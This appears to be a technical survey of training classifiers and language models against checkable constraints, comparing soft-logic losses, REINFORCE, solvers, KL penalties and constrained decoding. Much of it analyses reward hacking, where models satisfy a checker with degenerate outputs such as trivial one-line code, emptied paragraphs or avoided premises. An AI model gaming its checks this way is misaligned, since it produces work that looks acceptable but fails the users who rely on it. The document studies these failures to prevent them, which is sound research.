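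| Combination method | Binary, 1 | Binary, 10 | Graded, 1 | Graded, 10 | Soft logic, 1 | Soft logic, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 3.24% | 24.72% | 1.92% | 22.72% | 3.60% | 2.29% |
| Rising multiplier | 22.66% | 21.32% | 20.97% | 21.23% | 20.24% | 20.20% |
| Protect the task | 7.06% | 7.80% | 22.70% | 21.65% | 20.73% | 13.93% |
| Protect the constraint | 11.80% | 20.40% | 8.75% | 1.78% | 3.54% | 1.73% |
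| Two-way projection | 2.11% | 2.18% | 7.04% | 20.40% | 6.16% | 1.17% |

Several very different combinations nearly eliminated the classifier's rule violations, while many others had no effect. No combination raised accuracy by more than 0.4 points.

With a binary reward and a fixed multiplier, results got worse with more samples, an exception to Song and Lee's conclusion that they tend to improve. The violation rate rose from 3.24% with one sample to 17.02% with five and 24.72% with ten, and accuracy fell from 64.2% to 63.3%. The standard deviations were 5.3, 11.7 and 2.4 points, which would fit one failed run in ten with one sample, six or seven with five samples, and all ten with ten samples.

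The most likely cause is that more samples made the penalty stronger. If the code adds up the penalties, ten samples make the constraint loss about ten times as large. If it averages over only the violating samples, a model that violates the constraint 20% of the time is penalized in 20% of steps with one sample and in 89% with ten. Either way, a multiplier that suits one sample would be too large for ten. Song and Lee don't say how they combine the samples, so this is a guess.

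Averaging over the five combination methods gives a fairer test of the claim:

| Task and loss | Decoded output | 1 sample | 5 samples | 10 samples | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, soft logic | 13.4% | 10.9% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.1% |
| Entailment, binary | 12.9% | 9.4% | 9.2% | 15.3% | – |
| Entailment, graded | 21.8% | 12.3% | 15.5% | 17.6% | – |
| Roles, soft logic | 18.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 18.4% |
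| Roles, binary | 19.4% | 19.9% | 19.2% | 19.6% | – |
| Roles, graded | 19.2% | 16.1% | 17.1% | 15.4% | – |

On entailment, more samples helped soft logic but made both forms of REINFORCE worse. On role labelling, ten samples gave the lowest rates for soft logic and graded rewards, but five samples did worse than one.

Song and Lee reached their more favourable conclusion by scoring each combination with a weighted harmonic mean of task performance and constraint satisfaction, then averaging each strategy's five best scores. This leaves out most of the failures. It is also unfair to the exhaustive strategy, whose average includes all five of its combinations, while the average for every other strategy excludes the worst ten of fifteen. On entailment, three of the five exhaustive combinations had violation rates of 2.5% or less.

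### Duplicate roles

For role labelling, Song and Lee trained on only 3% of the labelled data. The baseline had an F1 of 84.72 and a violation rate of about 20%. With binary rewards, the violation rate stayed between 18.9% and 22.5% in 17 of the 20 settings. It fell to between 14% and 16% in the other three, which all used a rising multiplier.

One reason may be that a duplicate role involves only two tags in a long sentence, while a binary reward penalises all the tags equally. Graded rewards did better, with a lowest rate of 9.05%. But the graded penalty is also smaller, because it is the number of duplicated start tags divided by the sentence length. A thirty-word sentence with two senders scores 0.07, whereas the binary penalty is 1. The graded reward may therefore have worked better because its penalties were smaller rather than because it was more informative. Scaling the binary reward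 down to the same average size would test this.

Soft logic gave the lowest rate, 5.73%, with ten samples and a rising multiplier. F1 was 84.49, within the noise of the baseline. Soft logic suits this rule because the penalty removes the weaker candidate and leaves the stronger one unchanged. For example, if two words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 of starting the sender, the Gödel connectives that Song and Lee used lower only the 0.6.

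The rising multiplier did not help on entailment, where all 13 of its settings ended between 20% and 23%, but it succeeded with soft logic on role labelling. Song and Lee call this success inconsistent with their other results and do not explain it. The best method on one task is therefore not a reliable choice for another.

### Satisfying a rule by making its premise false

An implication holds whenever its premise is false, so a model that never labels a book as science fiction can't break the rule that science fiction is fiction. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) calls this a constraint satisfaction shortcut and warns that it is especially a problem when constraints provide most of the supervision.

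Training often takes the shortcut of satisfying a rule by lowering the probability of its premise. Suppose the rule is that science fiction implies fiction, and an undertrained model gives a science fiction book a probability of 0.2 for "science fiction" and 0.1 for "fiction". The right correction would raise both. The average REINFORCE step instead lowers the logit for "science fiction" by 0.144 and raises the one for "fiction" by only 0.018. Song and Lee's soft implication has the value max(1 − 0.2, 0.1) = 0.8, so a step lowers the probability of "science fiction" and leaves "fiction" unchanged. With this formula, training lowers the premise's probability whenever the two probabilities add up to less than 1.

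In the entailment task, a classifier that never predicts a contradiction satisfies rules 2, 3 and 4 completely. Training on the labelled pairs discourages this, because many of them are contradictions. Accuracy didn't fall in most of Song and Lee's settings, so their models can't have stopped predicting contradictions on pairs like those in the test set. On unlabelled pairs, however, only the rules constrain the model's predictions.

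An overall violation rate can't show whether a model has taken the shortcut of making fewer premises true. If the premise holds for 400 of 1,000 pairs and the model breaks the rule on 200, the rate is 20%. If training reduces the true premises to 40 and the model breaks the rule on 20, the rate falls to 2%, but the model still breaks the rule half the time when it applies. Reporting either the violation rate among cases with a true premise or the number of such cases would reveal the shortcut.

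*Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) uses the loss to try to prevent what it describes as models overfitting to one easy way of satisfying a rule. The loss considers how each input satisfies the rule, using learned variables to distinguish between the possible ways. The paper reports gains in both accuracy and constraint satisfaction.

### Compiling a Python function into a loss

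Writing a separate loss for every rule takes work, and comparing losses takes more. *Pylon* (Ahmed, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a library that builds the loss from a Python function written by the user. The function takes the model's outputs and returns true or false, and one more line of code turns it into a loss.

One example is a model that labels words as people, places and so on, and also finds relations between them. The first rule requires the subject of a "lives in" relation to be a person, which is easy to write in logic. The second requires fewer than half the words to be labelled as people. This takes one line of Python, but a direct translation into logic would have to list every acceptable labelling, and the number of labellings grows exponentially with sentence length.

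For small problems, Pylon can compute the loss by checking every possible output. If it recognises logical structure in the code, it can compile the rule into a circuit that reuses intermediate results, or use soft logic. Otherwise it draws samples. Pylon's developers point out that the checker can pass a sampled output to any external resource, such as a database or another program.

All these methods aim to minimise the semantic loss, exactly or approximately:

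L = −log P(the output satisfies the constraint).

If the book's two labels, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4, are treated as independent, they break the rule with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the loss is −log(1 − 0.42) = −log 0.58 ≈ 0.54.

The REINFORCE objective in the basic recipe minimises the violation probability itself. The logarithm in Pylon's loss divides that objective's gradient by the probability of satisfying the constraint. In the two-outcome model, where p is the violation probability, the gradient is p(1−p) for REINFORCE and p for Pylon's loss. At p = 0.99 these are 0.0099 and 0.99, so Pylon's gradient is a hundred times larger. At p = 0.01 they are almost equal. The logarithm therefore helps a model that nearly always violates the constraint, but not one that rarely does.

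The gradient can also be written as

∇L = −E[∇log p(y|x), given that y satisfies the constraint].

This is ordinary supervised training in which the labels are the model's own outputs that satisfy the constraint, much like the filtered self-training that the parse-tree constraint produced. A sampling version averages the log-probability gradient over the samples that satisfy the constraint. Ahmed, Li and colleagues derive their sampled gradient with the REINFORCE identity, so the difference is in the objective, not in how the gradient passes through the samples.

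If no sample satisfies the constraint, this average is zero divided by zero. With ten samples, that happens 35% of the time when the model satisfies the constraint in one output out of ten, and 90% of the time when it does so in one out of a hundred. Sampling is therefore least likely to provide a gradient when the model rarely satisfies the constraint, which is when the logarithm's gradient should be strongest. According to Song and Lee, Pylon's code has one loss for satisfying samples and another for violating ones. When every sample violates the constraint, the code presumably still produces an update, but only by penalising those samples, which doesn't identify a better output.

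A one-line checker can still be wrong. Pylon's introductory example has three outputs, each 0 or 1, and describes the constraint as allowing only one of them to be 1. The function tests whether the first output differs from the second and the second from the third. Only 010 and 101 pass, so the function wrongly rejects 100 and 001 and wrongly accepts 101. The training data fixes the third output at 1, which leaves 101 as the only output that passes, so training pushes the model towards violating the rule as described.

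### Enforcing the rules with a solver

All these losses only encourage consistency, but a solver can guarantee it by choosing the labels after the network has computed its probabilities. *GLUECons* (Rajaby Faghihi, Nafar and colleagues, 2023) compared both approaches on nine tasks.

The solver uses integer linear programming, which searches for the best whole-number solution under linear constraints. Each possible label becomes a variable that is 1 if the solver chooses that label and 0 otherwise. The solver maximises the total log-probability of the chosen labels. The rule that contradiction is symmetric becomes a constraint that two variables must be equal.

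Suppose the network gives the pair (A, B) probabilities of 0.45 for contradiction, 0.40 for neutral and 0.15 for entailment. For (B, A) it gives 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. The most likely labels, taken separately, are "contradiction" and "neutral", which break the rule. The solver instead compares the joint probabilities of consistent labels. Two contradictions have a joint probability of 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.09, and two neutral labels have 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, so it picks "neutral" for both, and the more confident prediction overrides the less confident one. A classifier trained with the constraint can't do this at test time, because it still processes one pair at a time.

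The methods differ in which constraints they accept:

| Method | Linear constraints | Logical rules | Any program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft logic with rising multipliers | Yes | After conversion | No |
| Sampling loss from Pylon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integer programming solver | Yes | After conversion | No |
| A* search | No general method | No general method | No |

For most of the tasks, the next table gives each method's change in accuracy or F1 and the violation rates after training. The solver's violation rate is always zero.

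| Task | Score without constraints | Soft logic | Sampling | Solver | Violations: none, soft logic, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit images | 94.23 | +0.14 | −1.17 | +0.24 | 7.17%, 8.32%, 9.04% |
| Cause-and-effect questions | 74.77 | +2.17 | +2.54 | +4.03 | 8.60%, 11.36%, 4.37% |
| Entailment | 74.00 | +0.25 | +0.55 | +8.90 | 9.48%, 7.26%, 5.00% |
| Consistent beliefs | 94.90 | +0.94 | −0.29 | +0.21 | 0.22%, 0.16%, 0.01% |
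| Entities and relations | 90.15 | −1.00 | −0.30 | +3.02 | 20.32%, 16%, 16.7% |
| Tagging spans of words | 89.56 | +0.97 | −0.17 | +0.61 | 2.19%, 0.99%, 0.16% |
| Digits from their sums | 9.01 | +89.39 | +89.55 | −2.11 | 96.92%, 3.18%, 2.86% |

The solver usually improved the score more than training did, by more than eight points on entailment. The sampling loss generally reduced violations more than soft logic did. Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues say that training succeeded in reducing violations, but both training methods increased them on digit images, and soft logic also increased them on cause-and-effect questions.

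Recognising digits from their sums is the clear exception. The network sees two images of digits and is told only their sum, so the constraint supplies all the supervision. Both training methods reached about 98.5% accuracy, as good as training on the digit labels. The solver didn't help, because an untrained network's probabilities contain no information to combine. Sampling works here because satisfying outputs are easy to find. Two random digits have the required sum 6.7% of the time, so ten samples include a match about half the time.

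The Sudoku results are harder to interpret. The methods had to fill in a single puzzle, with no training examples and no other puzzles to generalise to. On a 9 × 9 grid, the solver satisfied 100% of the constraints, soft logic 96% and sampling 87%. Only the solver succeeded, since a Sudoku is unsolved until every constraint is satisfied. All three methods reached 100% on a 6 × 6 grid. The 87% figure for sampling is also inconsistent with the violation rate of 18.88% in the same table. The comparison barely tests learning, because solvers are designed to find a valid grid.

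The solver increased the time per prediction by 13% to 45%, whereas gradient-based inference more than doubled it on role labelling. The sampling loss increased training time by 2% to 33% on every task except digit sums, where training took almost seven times as long. Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues describe sampling as needing more computation than soft logic, but soft logic was slower on three of the seven tasks where both were measured. On digit sums, soft logic took 197 milliseconds per step and sampling took 90.

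Soft-logic training followed by the solver sometimes worked better than the solver alone. With a tenth of the entailment data, the solver alone added 7.75 points, and the combination added 10.1. On entities and relations with all the data, however, soft-logic training cut the solver's gain from 3.02 to 1.64 points. Training with constraints was most useful on that task when labels were scarce. Soft logic and sampling both lowered the score with the full data, but with a fifth of the data they added 2.42 and 3.36 points respectively, still less than the solver's 8.86.

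The solver has an advantage only when related inputs are available at test time and the rules are true. The symmetry rule can't be applied to a single sentence pair. Contradiction is symmetric because of what the labels mean, but the parse-tree constraint sometimes conflicted with the correct roles, and strictly enforcing it lowered F1.

### Semantic loss against a guarantee

In results from October 2026, *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* compares an exact semantic loss with a semantic probabilistic layer built into the network, testing both on 18 tasks. The layer guarantees that outputs satisfy the constraints by setting the probability of every violating output to zero and rescaling the rest.

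For the book, independent labels give four possible outputs. The violating one, science fiction but not fiction, has probability 0.42. The layer removes it and divides the others by 0.58:

| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction and fiction | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Fiction only | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Science fiction only | 0.42 | 0 |

With the layer, the most likely output changes from one that violates the constraint to a consistent labelling. Unlike a solver, the layer is also used during training, so the network learns with the constraint applied.

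The next table gives F1 for six tasks with the correct formula. Consistency, in brackets, is the share of test predictions that satisfy the formula. The layer's consistency is always 1.

| Task | Neither | Semantic loss | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi preferences | 0.16 (0.06) | 0.18 (0.88) | 0.29 |
| Sudoku | 0.74 (0.11) | 0.85 (0.23) | 0.79 |
| Logical patterns in images | 0.72 (0.19) | 0.72 (0.21) | 0.70 |
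| Objects and their categories | 0.52 (0.63) | 0.53 (0.70) | 0.35 |
| Road scenes | 0.27 (0.65) | 0.28 (0.81) | 0.31 |
| Paths on a game map | 0.78 (0.86) | 0.77 (0.91) | 0.87 |

The semantic loss raised consistency wherever there was clear room for improvement, but the gains ranged from large to negligible. The loss is computed exactly for these networks, so sampling noise can't explain the small gains. Even with the loss, more than three quarters of the Sudoku predictions still broke the rules.

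On sushi preferences, consistency rose from 6% to 88%, but precision fell from 0.34 to 0.19 and accuracy from 0.76 to 0.72. The network had learned to produce valid answers but not correct ones. Guaranteeing consistency with the layer does not always solve this problem and can also reduce accuracy. The layer's F1 was much higher on sushi preferences but much lower on objects and their categories.

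In the same experiments, language models wrote many of the formulas from descriptions, and some were wrong. One formula admitted only 2% of the valid outputs on a second image-pattern task, and training with it lowered consistency with the correct formula from 0.66 to 0.42. The correct labels often violated the faulty formula, so the task loss and the semantic loss conflicted. Formulas that were too loose harmed consistency less. On the game map, two formulas admitted 1.75 times as many outputs as the correct one, and consistency still rose by 0.08 with one and 0.01 with the other.

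## Code that must compile: satisfying the check with worse outputs

A model trained to write code that compiles can learn to satisfy this constraint by writing worse code, as a 2021 experiment shows. Compilation seems well suited to REINFORCE because Python's compiler can check a program's syntax in one call. Soft logic can express a consistency rule for labels in one line, but it can't practically express all of Python's syntax, where a bracket may close ten lines after it opens and a line's indentation determines which block it belongs to.

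### One-line functions

In *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) trained a 117-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture on Python functions from GitHub. Every training function compiled and had fewer than 128 tokens, but only 56% of the model's own functions compiled. Small errors add up over a sequence, so an average of one wrong token in 200 is enough to spoil 44% of functions that are 115 tokens long.

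The reward b(y) is 1 if the code compiles and 0 otherwise. The checker calls a standard Python routine that tests syntax without running the function, so a function that returns an undefined variable still passes.

REINFORCE with this reward quickly raised the compilation rate by a large margin, but it also moved the model far from the original. Most of the model's functions became one-liners, such as a method that returns a single stored value. Their syntax trees, which represent the logical structure of the code, had far fewer nodes. Two standard diversity scores improved, but Korbak and colleagues attribute this to the short outputs. Across 1,000 samples, the model used a narrower vocabulary.

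Length isn't part of the reward, but short functions have fewer places for an error. Suppose each line has a 10% chance of a syntax error, and the model writes one-line and ten-line functions equally often. The one-liners compile 90% of the time and the others 35%, for an overall rate of 62%. Writing only one-liners raises the rate to 90% without making any line more reliable. This is probably easier to learn than Python's syntax, because the model only has to end its functions sooner.

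Korbak and colleagues also tried multiplying the reward by a(y), the probability that the original model gave to the function, to reward code that both compiled and resembled the original model's. The trained model's code eventually compiled every time, but only because it kept writing one function, a two-line method that sets an owner's ID. Expected reward is an average, so a model maximises it by always producing the output with the highest reward. Here that was the original model's most probable compiling function, which was shorter and simpler than its typical output.

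### Conditioning the original model on compiling

Korbak and colleagues' alternative starts by specifying how often the model should produce each output:

p(y) = a(y)b(y) / Z,

where Z is the original model's compilation rate. This is the distribution we would get by sampling from the original model and discarding everything that doesn't compile. It keeps the relative frequencies of the compiling functions, and of all distributions that always compile, it has the smallest KL divergence from the original.

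Suppose the original model writes a useful function with probability 0.3, a trivial one with probability 0.1 and code that doesn't compile with probability 0.6. Then Z, the probability that the code compiles, is 0.4, and conditioning on compiling gives 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for the useful function and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for the trivial one.

| Distribution | Useful | Trivial | Doesn't compile | Expected reward | KL from original |
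|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Conditioned on compiling | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Always useful | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Always trivial | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

Pure reward maximisation does not favour any of the last three rows over the others. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same lack of preference in current training with verifiers. Conditioning doesn't measure usefulness either, and it keeps the useful function more probable only because the original model already gave it a higher probability.

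To approximate this target, Korbak and colleagues used a distributional policy gradient, which weights each sample's log-probability gradient by p(y)/π(y), where π is the model being trained. At the start, π equals a, so with a baseline of 1, both compiling functions get a weight of 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 and failing code gets −1. This initial update has the same direction as the REINFORCE update but is larger.

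The methods differ once the model drifts. Suppose it now writes the useful function with probability 0.3, the trivial one with probability 0.6 and failing code with probability 0.1. REINFORCE still gives both compiling functions a reward of 1. The distributional weights are 0.75/0.3 − 1 = 1.5 for the useful function and 0.25/0.6 − 1 = −0.58 for the trivial one, so the distributional method makes the trivial function less likely even though it compiles.

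In the experiment, this method steadily improved the compilation rate, kept the original diversity and made functions only slightly shorter. Some shortening is unavoidable because shorter functions are more likely to compile. In the example with one-line and ten-line functions, keeping only those that compile raises the share of one-line functions from 50% to 72%.

The method requires the original model's probability for every sample, and the weights can vary widely. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the baseline to reduce this noise. One of the paper's constraints required the word "amazing", which appeared in about one in 10,000 of the original model's outputs. With batches of 256, the model needed a million samples to include the word half the time with the baseline, and never reached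 that rate without it.

### What a KL penalty aims for

The more common safeguard is the KL penalty described earlier. With the original model as the reference, the objective is

E[b(y)] − β KL(π ‖ a) = Σ π(y) [b(y) − β log(π(y)/a(y))].

Since b(y) = β log e^(b(y)/β), we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (a(y)e^(b(y)/β)) ).

The denominator becomes a probability distribution when we divide it by its sum, Z_β. Call the result p_β(y) = a(y)e^(b(y)/β) / Z_β. The objective is then

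β log Z_β − β KL(π ‖ p_β).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals p_β. The optimum is therefore the original model with the weight of every compiling output multiplied by e^(1/β). In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the original model as a prior and the exponential factor as evidence, which makes the optimum a Bayesian posterior.

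For the three-output example, different values of β give:

| β | Useful | Trivial | Doesn't compile | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00007 | 0.92 |

The useful function stays three times as likely as the trivial one at every β above zero, and the optimum approaches the conditioned distribution as β approaches zero. When β is exactly zero, the objective is pure reward maximisation again, and the two functions score the same.

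Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, suggests choosing the compilation rate and working out β from it. If A is the original rate and μ the desired one,

1/β = log(μ/(1−μ)) + log((1−A)/A).

A target pass rate of 90% requires β = 0.23 if the original model passes 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it passes half the time, so the same β has different effects on easy and hard prompts. Small values hardly limit the pass rate. With a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.04, even an original pass rate of one in a million would rise above 99.99% at the optimum.

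### When training misses the target

A KL penalty has not reliably protected quality. In a follow-up, *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) gave a 125-million-parameter model the name and arguments of a function and had it write the body. The distributional method raised the compilation rate from about 40% to 65%. REINFORCE again shortened the functions. With a KL penalty whose weight changed during training, the model wrote longer functions with a lot of repetition and simpler syntax trees.

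The same paper has an even clearer example, in which a translation model had to render English number words as digits, so that "two" became "2" in French. Trained with REINFORCE, the model learned to put all the digits at the end of its output, which satisfied the checker but ruined the translation. The KL-penalised model hardly changed. The distributional method raised the success rate from 0.6% to about 70% with almost no loss of translation quality.

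Dymetman attributes part of the problem to models that can't represent the target. In a toy example, a model writes three symbols from an alphabet of three, and the last must match the first. The trained model chooses its last symbol based only on the middle one, so it can't follow the rule in general, but it can satisfy the rule by repeating one symbol. At β = 0.2, the three strings that do this make up 97% of its outputs, and at β = 0.1 a single one of them does.

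KL(π ‖ p) mainly penalises a policy π for producing outputs that the target p excludes, while KL(p ‖ π) penalises it for missing outputs that the target includes. In the code example, a policy that always writes the useful function has a KL(π ‖ p) of only 0.29, but its KL(p ‖ π) is infinite because it never writes the trivial function. The KL-penalised objective uses KL(π ‖ p), and the distributional policy gradient uses KL(p ‖ π).

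Dymetman treats the collapse as a failure because the same model could have come much closer to the target. But the version that minimises the second divergence satisfies the rule only 39% of the time, compared with 35% before training, which is too low for a hard constraint. Under either divergence, the toy model trades variety against validity.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off with a seven-billion-parameter model that writes proofs for the Lean proof checker. The model trained using GRPO without a KL penalty did much better than the original model on the first try, but the original did better when both had 16 tries. Using a family of objectives between the two divergences, the researchers could trade first-try accuracy for more theorems solved in 256 tries.

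GRPO with β = 0.1 also kept most hard theorems solvable but improved fewer of them. At the theoretical optimum for this β, a theorem originally solved 1% of the time would be solved more than 99% of the time. The 200-step runs evidently stopped far from that optimum, so the penalty may have preserved diversity mainly by slowing the model's drift.

### Training models to write valid JSON

More recent work applies policy gradients to JSON, a text format for passing named fields and values between programs. A JSON schema specifies which fields an output may or must contain and what type each value has. Like a compiler, a validator can check whether an output follows these rules without checking whether the values are right.

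In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 schemas, many long and deeply nested. They couldn't produce enough valid examples for the complex ones, which made ordinary supervised training difficult. They used reinforcement learning instead, since it needs only a validator to check the model's outputs. They sampled several responses per prompt, compared each reward with the average of the others and updated the model with PPO, an algorithm that limits the size of each update. The total reward also included a score from a learned reward model.

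The validator's score is the share of correct tokens in the output. If a missing bracket makes the text unreadable, the validator splits it at the error and scores what it can. Like the length-normalised letter count, this score penalises a single error less in a longer output. One wrong token gives a score of 0.95 in a 20-token output and 0.995 in a 200-token output, although both outputs may be unusable.

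The table shows the share of valid outputs on held-out schemas, including tasks with special formats and escaped characters.

| Model | Before training | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 28.51% | 56.48% | 72.50% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 36.45% | 60.59% | 79.67% |

GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, scored 61.06%. The large advantage over supervised training is partly due to the shortage of good examples for the supervised models.

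The graded score helped less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. In short runs with the smaller model, a pass-or-fail reward gave 31.15% and the graded validator gave 35.59%. Letting the model write comments about the structure before each field raised the pass-or-fail result to 44.89%. The validator ignored these comments. Planning the output seems to have helped more than finer feedback about errors.

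Results on other tasks were mixed. On a test of calling software tools through JSON, the larger model scored 70.10% after reinforcement learning and 52.69% after supervised training, but the smaller model scored lower after reinforcement learning (57.00%) than after supervised training (64.10%). When the smaller model had to answer questions in JSON, its score rose from 35.40% to 43.20% on a mathematics test and fell from 62.38% to 57.99% on a general-knowledge test.

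A validity reward alone has the same weakness as the compilation reward. If every field in a schema is optional, an empty object passes. Other projects therefore reward content too. *Think Inside the JSON* (2025) uses GRPO with both format and correctness rewards to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which took 20 hours on eight H100 GPUs. *RL-Struct* (2025) also combines several rewards and reports that its model learned valid syntax quickly and improved the content afterwards. Syntax is easier to get right, so a rising total reward early in training is weak evidence that the content is improving.

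By 2026, simple schemas no longer distinguished models well. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) reports results for an eight-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which fills in text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The model satisfied 88–96% of the schemas in an older test before reinforcement learning and nearly all of them afterward. On harder schemas from GitHub, it satisfied 60.55% before training, 69.44% after training with a standard policy-gradient method, and 81.10% with a version that assigns credit more precisely.

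### Guaranteeing the format during generation

Constrained decoding prevents such failures without training, much as a solver can enforce constraints on a classifier's labels. Before the model picks each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) call it the dominant technology for structured outputs and compare six implementations on 10,000 real schemas.

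However, blocking tokens one at a time doesn't produce the conditioned distribution p(y). Suppose a field accepts only "yes" or "not applicable", and a model that writes letter by letter gives "no" a probability of 0.89, "not applicable" 0.01 and "yes" 0.10. The decoder allows "n" and then "o" because they could begin "not applicable". Once the model has written them, the decoder forces it to continue, so "not applicable" comes out 90% of the time. Discarding invalid answers and sampling again would instead give "yes" 91% of the time.

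A correct format therefore doesn't guarantee correct values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models passed the JSON check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. On 115 items from audio sources, the benchmark also compared prompts containing the schema with schema enforcement by the model's provider:

| Model | JSON pass rate, prompt only | With enforcement | Value accuracy, prompt only | With enforcement |
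|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

Enforcement hardly changed the values. It also fell short of a 100% pass rate, and GPT-5.4's rate dropped. Enforcement guarantees that output matches the schema only if the software supports every feature of the schema and the model finishes its output, so a commercial option labelled as enforcement may not provide this guarantee.

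Constrained decoding also needs a checker that can judge unfinished output. A checker can do this for brackets and field names, but a unit test has to run the whole program. Rejection sampling works with any checker because it generates a complete output, tests it and tries again if it fails. It samples exactly from the model's distribution conditioned on passing the check. The 2021 code model's output compiled 56% of the time, so rejection sampling would take 1.8 attempts on average. Korbak and colleagues decided against it for interactive code completion because the user would have to wait for complete functions, but for most other uses it would have been simpler than training and would have guaranteed that the code compiled.

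Training becomes worthwhile when valid outputs are rare. If only one output in 10,000 contains a required word, rejection sampling would take 10,000 attempts on average to produce it. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that an autoregressive model generally can't match the conditioned distribution exactly, so fine-tuning alone can't provide both the guarantee and the right distribution. It therefore trains a model to approximate the target and applies rejection sampling to its outputs. A closer approximation reduces the number of attempts and brings the accepted outputs closer to the target distribution. A model that passes the check by repeating one trivial function would also need few attempts, but rejection sampling can't restore the functions it no longer writes.

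## Checkable instructions for language models: what the checker misses

A short program can check many of the instructions that people add to their requests, such as "use exactly four bullet points" or "mention this word three times". The check covers even less of the output than compilation does, because the number of bullet points does not depend on their content. Training on such checks can fail in three ways, each needing a different remedy: the checker is wrong, the checker is right but covers only part of what the user wanted, or the model never writes an output that passes.

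*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) turned such checks into a benchmark called IFEval. Its 541 prompts draw on 25 types of constraint, including keyword counts, capital letters and JSON format. In November 2023, GPT-4 satisfied every constraint in 76.89% of the prompts.

*Tulu 3* (2024) used the same checks as rewards and introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". About half of its 30,000 training prompts had checkable constraints, and the rest were mathematics problems. An output earned 10 points if it passed and none otherwise, and PPO updated the model with a KL penalty. The IFEval score of the eight-billion-parameter model rose only from 81.1% to 82.4%. Some runs reached 84.8% but tended to do worse on other tests. With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01), the outputs no longer had meaningful content. Even at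 β = 0.1, when asked for the length of a pen in five paragraphs, the model wrote only the headings "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5".

### Training on many constraints

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraints. They wrote 58 new constraints for the IFBench test and 29 for training. One IFBench constraint requires two statements for every question in the response, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

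Their training works as follows:

1. Take a request from a public dataset and add one or more constraints from IFEval's 25 types and the 29 new ones. A list of known conflicts rules out contradictory combinations.
2. Sample 16 responses from the model.
3. Check every constraint in every response separately.
4. Add up the results to get the response's reward, and update the model with GRPO.

The reward is Σ vᵢmᵢwᵢ, where vᵢ is the checker's result for constraint i, mᵢ is a multiplier and wᵢ is a weight. If every multiplier and weight is 1, a response that meets three of four constraints gets a reward of 3. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, and 2,000 training steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

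Pyatkin and colleagues started from the version of Tülu 3 before its reinforcement learning stage. Training raised its IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2%. Its score on IFBench, which tests constraints it had not trained on, rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, so it still failed more than half of those prompts. The largest gain was on rules about individual words, from 7.0% to 48.1%. The score on rules about counts rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%.

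Variety in the training data helped. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave the best results, although IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. Models trained on "at most N sentences" with N from 20 to 40 and tested with N from 1 to 20 did worse than models whose training range included the test range. This suggests that a model partly learns particular values of a constraint instead of the general rule.

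Pyatkin and colleagues also used the same prompts and checkers for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Reinforcement learning with GRPO clearly outperformed DPO on the familiar constraints in IFEval, scoring 89.65% to DPO's 79.67%. On IFBench, the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%, a difference well within the sampling error for 300 prompts.

### The weight of one violation in eight

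As explained earlier, GRPO gives more weight to whichever outcome is rarer in a group. In terms of the counts in the group, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a passing output's advantage as √(failures/passes), and a failing output gets −√(passes/failures). For a group of eight:

| Violations | Each satisfying output | Each violating output | Sum of positive advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
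| 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
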